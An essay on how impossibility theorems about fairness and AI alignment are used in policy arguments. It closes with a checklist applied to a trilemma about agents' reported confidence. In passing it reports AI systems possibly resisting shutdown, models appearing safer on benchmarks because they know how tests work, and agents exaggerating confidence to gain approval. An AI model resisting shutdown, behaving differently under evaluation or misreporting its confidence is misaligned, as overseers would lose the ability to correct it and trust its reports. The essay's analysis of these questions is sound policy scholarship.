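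Theorems are less useful for choosing among the policies that remain. People used the fairness theorem to defend COMPAS, and the Philadelphia brief used it to oppose risk tools in bail decisions. Impossibility claims about alignment can also be used to support opposing policies. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He argues that no general solution exists. Together, these positions would imply a permanent ban, but Großmann does not propose one. He wants to spend resources now on making institutions more resilient to harm from AI. Someone eager to build AI could argue from the same premise that waiting is pointless. These policies differ because people disagree about how dangerous unverified systems are and how much harm society can absorb.

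Sahoo and colleagues recommend that funding agencies favour research on reducing the exponents in the bounds of their RLHF trilemma over small improvements to existing methods. This is weak guidance, because their paper does not prove those bounds. They also advise developers to record and justify which values or threats they leave out. That advice is sound even if the trilemma is false, since any real training process leaves something out.

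Critics can also draw policy conclusions too quickly, because refuting an argument for one policy doesn't establish the case for its rival. Thorstad suggests that doubts about AI catastrophe may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. That is reasonable to the extent that people's concern about AI rested on the arguments he rejects, but it has less force for people whose concern comes from tests of current systems or from the risk of their misuse.

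The two histories differ mainly in the question that remains once everyone accepts the proof. With COMPAS, better data could show how many people each policy would wrongly detain or release, but a court or legislature would still have to decide how to weigh one person's needless detention against another's injury. With the power-seeking theorems, the main open question is factual: whether, and how often, trained systems pursue goals that make them resist shutdown. People disagree about whether uncontrolled resistance will happen, but few would dispute that it is bad.

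This contrast has exceptions. The fairness debate includes factual disputes, such as how accurately arrests reflect offences. The theorems of Arrow and Eckersley leave open the value question of whose preferences an AI system should follow when people disagree. It would be a mistake to tell a legislature that all alignment questions are technical or that all fairness questions are political.

Factual questions about AI can also be hard to answer by testing. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's knowledge of testing can make it look safer than it is. For this reason, Transluce studied real coding sessions instead of staged ones. A regulator who relies on tests should also ask for evidence from ordinary use.

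### Questions to ask before citing a theorem

The two histories suggest five questions for anyone who wants to use a theorem in a policy argument:

1. What are the theorem's conditions, and what do its ordinary-sounding words mean in the proof?
2. Does it cover every case, or only count how many possible cases behave in a certain way?
3. Which assumption is least realistic, and what happens to the conclusion without it?
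4. Does the theorem apply equally to the alternative that the policy favours?
5. What is left to decide, and does it depend on facts, values or both?

A regulator might cite the Behavioral Credibility Trilemma to support a rule that AI agents may never act without human approval. The regulator would argue that a proof shows autonomous agents cannot be honest about their confidence, so people should make the decisions.

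This is too broad because the theorem assumes that approval depends on the agent's reported confidence, that the agent gains from approval, and that some tasks are beyond its reliable competence. An agent whose training gave it no reason to seek approval would not fit the model. The theorem also defines "calibrated" more strictly than is usual for risk scores. The agent's reported confidence must match its true chance of success on every task, whereas a risk score only has to be right on average among people with the same score.

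The second question causes no difficulty, because the result covers every policy in the model and does not rely on counting goals. On the third question, the least realistic assumption is that anyone needs all three properties at their exact maximum. If the reward for approval is small, exaggeration may occur only on tasks just below the threshold. The regulator would need to show that this amount of exaggeration is harmful.

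The fourth question is the most damaging to the proposal. Lovén and colleagues derive the conflict from the pattern of rewards, not from how the agent reasons, so an employee who benefits when a manager approves a project, and knows that the manager wants at least 80% confidence, has the same incentive to exaggerate. Similarly, the fairness theorems apply to judges as well as software. The trilemma is therefore no reason to think people are better supervisors, though there may be other reasons.

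The remaining questions concern facts and values. Researchers can compare agents' stated confidence with their success rates, although Lovén and colleagues show that halving the size of the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. The regulator must then decide where to set the threshold and how much exaggeration to tolerate, which may be more for minor software changes than for medical advice. An agent can report its confidence truthfully and still get approval for tasks above the threshold, so the theorem gives no reason to require a person's consent for those tasks.
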